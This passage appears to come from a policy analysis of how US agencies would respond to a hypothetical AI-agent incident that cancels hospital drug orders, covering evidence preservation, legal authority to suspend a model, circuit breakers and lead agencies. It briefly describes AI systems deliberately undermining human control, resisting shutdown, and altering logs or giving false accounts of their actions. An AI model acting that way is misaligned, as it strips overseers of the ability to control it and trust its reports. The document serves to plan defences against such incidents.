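Stopping the agents can destroy evidence too. Under the October guidance, developers should rebuild compromised systems but also keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), its logs and records of the actions its controls blocked. They can do both by making copies first, though a hospital with patients waiting may not want the delay.

The agencies could reduce this conflict by also collecting evidence from the victims. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive advises companies to keep their own logs where agents cannot alter them, and to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. With the hospitals' logs, CISA could warn others to look for canceled orders without waiting for the developer to finish its investigation or the FBI to find a suspect.

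### Who could order a suspension

Decisions reserved for senior officials are likely to come late again, and the decision to suspend the model would be the hardest. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, Center for a New American Security, 2025) reviews the main emergency powers. None of them clearly authorizes the government to order a private developer to suspend an AI service in the United States.

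| Power | Why it may not be enough |
| --- | --- |
| CISA emergency directives | Bind federal civilian agencies and contractors running systems for them, not other companies |
| National Emergencies Act | Lets the president activate more than 130 other laws but grants no new powers itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Requires a threat that comes largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Gives broad power over industry, but its key provisions had expired by November 2025 |

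Government lawyers might find another law, but hour 6 is too late to start looking for one. In practice, the developer would probably agree to a request from the president, or suspend the model before anyone asked. Someone would still have to find out how many hospitals depended on the model and weigh the harm to their patients against the danger of leaving it running.

The developer might be able to partly avoid that choice by stopping the agents from taking actions while letting hospitals continue to use the model to check prescriptions. Each hospital could also set a limit in advance, so that an agent pauses automatically after canceling, say, 20 orders in an hour.

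*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls such automatic measures circuit breakers, by analogy with the trading halts on stock exchanges, and recommends them for accidents. For an AI system that is deliberately undermining human control, it recommends increasingly severe steps that officials authorize, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and even power supplies. It acknowledges that the most severe steps could themselves be catastrophic.

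This is a sensible way to match the response to the danger, but officials would need to know whether they were facing an accident or an adversary, and nobody knows that at hour 6 of the hypothetical case. Companies could instead use circuit breakers first in every case, since they are easy to reset, and officials could keep the broader shutdowns for an AI system that resisted. Suspending the whole model falls between the two, because the developer can switch it back on, but that will not help a patient who received the wrong drug during the suspension.

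### The other three patterns

The people who first learn of a problem are also likely to lack the power to deal with it, as the FAA did on September 11. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that a government employee who receives a worrying report about an AI system may not know whom to tell, and that a senior official may not understand the danger. California, New York and the European Union have adopted reporting requirements for AI incidents, but The Future Society notes that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

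An AI incident could produce rival leaders with overlapping mandates. The Super Intelligence Force has given reporting and response to Emil Michael, critical infrastructure to Scott Kupor and law enforcement to Andrew Ferguson, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The hypothetical case would involve all three. Because the Force is advisory, its committees are more likely to make duplicate requests than to issue conflicting orders. Six agencies handled the Colonial shutdown without an open dispute, but that was easier because fuel was plainly the main problem.

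An AI incident is unlikely to reproduce a harmful split between the agency that regulates and the agency that responds, because no federal agency appears to enforce binding safety rules for AI models. TSA and DOE would still divide responsibility for the pipeline, but the main problem in 2021 was weak oversight, which could recur in AI without any split.

### Where the comparison fails

An AI incident may have no disaster area. A model's customers could be in every state, with too little damage in any one state for its governor to request a Stafford Act declaration. The anthrax letters and the cyber incidents also spread beyond a single scene, so they are better guides here than Katrina.

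The harm may also spread faster than officials can arrange a conference call. Vice President Cheney's shootdown authorization took roughly 20 minutes to reach the air defense sector. In that time, an AI agent could cancel thousands of orders. Disconnecting one computer may not stop the agent, because agents can work through several tools and online services. A well-chosen leader could still limit the damage over the following days, but only automatic controls could act in the first few minutes.

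In an AI incident, the developer would hold the evidence and be able to shut the system down. Colonial was in a similar position, but it controlled one pipeline, whereas an AI developer may serve customers in every sector. BP is a closer comparison because it controlled the leaking well and had caused the spill. But the Coast Guard had legal power to direct BP's cleanup, and no official has equivalent power over an AI developer.

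An AI model cannot always be shut down. In the second round of the European exercises, a rival model appeared that anyone could download. It was just as capable and had few safeguards. Once people have their own copies of a model, its developer cannot recall them.

Responders may also use the model they are investigating. If CISA's analysts were using it to search logs, they would lose that tool if the model were suspended, and their results would be suspect if it kept running. The October guidance recommends checking important facts with people and with models from a different family. Floods and power failures can also disable responders' equipment, as Katrina did, but they rarely cause it to give false answers.

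### Whether to name a lead agency for AI

Egan and colleagues want the president to make the Commerce Department's AI center the interagency lead for AI risks and fund it adequately. They also propose a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council, and response plans that specify who alerts senior officials. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends a separate AI emergency preparedness office and a clearer division of duties. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on seven games about foreign influence campaigns, calls for clarity about who leads when a campaign crosses state or agency boundaries.

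*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Without one, designating a leader may not help much, because people may not know when to call on that leader.

The opposing view is that all-hazards plans and sector leads would be enough, and the White House broadly took this view in its AI Action Plan. A hospital needs drugs whether a hacker or a faulty update canceled its order, and HHS already knows the hospitals. Several of the steps the RAND players preferred did not depend on the cause either. A new AI lead could also become one more claimant to authority, as the Principal Federal Official did during Katrina.

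Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, writes that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. If they do, agencies would have another reason to use ordinary plans, because they would get regular practice with them.

The opposing view is mostly right about relief. HHS should handle the hospitals and DOE the fuel, and a new AI office would only slow them down. But neither department can rank the needs of patients against those of the payments system, and neither has authority over the developer. The president needs someone to decide on suspending and restarting the model, because a sector lead cannot decide that for everyone. The Commerce center should advise that person, but it would be a poor choice to run the response because it has no experience managing shortages.

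### Remedies and their costs

| Likely pattern | Remedy with the best record | How it could work | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain cause | Handover rule, as for air accidents | A temporary leader manages relief, and the Attorney General decides when signs of a crime give the FBI priority over evidence | The first decision may be wrong, so the rule needs a way to reverse it |
| Evidence against warning | Joint investigation, though its record is mixed | FBI and CISA staff examine the developer's records together and issue a warning by a fixed deadline | A suspect may learn too much, and CISA is short of staff |
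| Information in the wrong place | Shared 24-hour line, as the FAA set up after September 11 | Developers and large customers call one office, which alerts the others | False alarms, and companies' reluctance to share secrets |
| Late senior decisions | Authority agreed in advance, as with dual-status command | Companies pause their own agents, and a named official or deputy decides on a wider suspension | A mistaken suspension could harm patients, and compelling a developer may require a new law |

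Agreeing on authority in advance would work better if hospitals could manage without the model for a day or two. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize a shutdown when they know the harm will be manageable. Hospitals could find out whether they can manage by practicing with their agents switched off. These drills would take pharmacists and nurses away from other work, but the official in charge would learn from them roughly how long a suspension could safely last.
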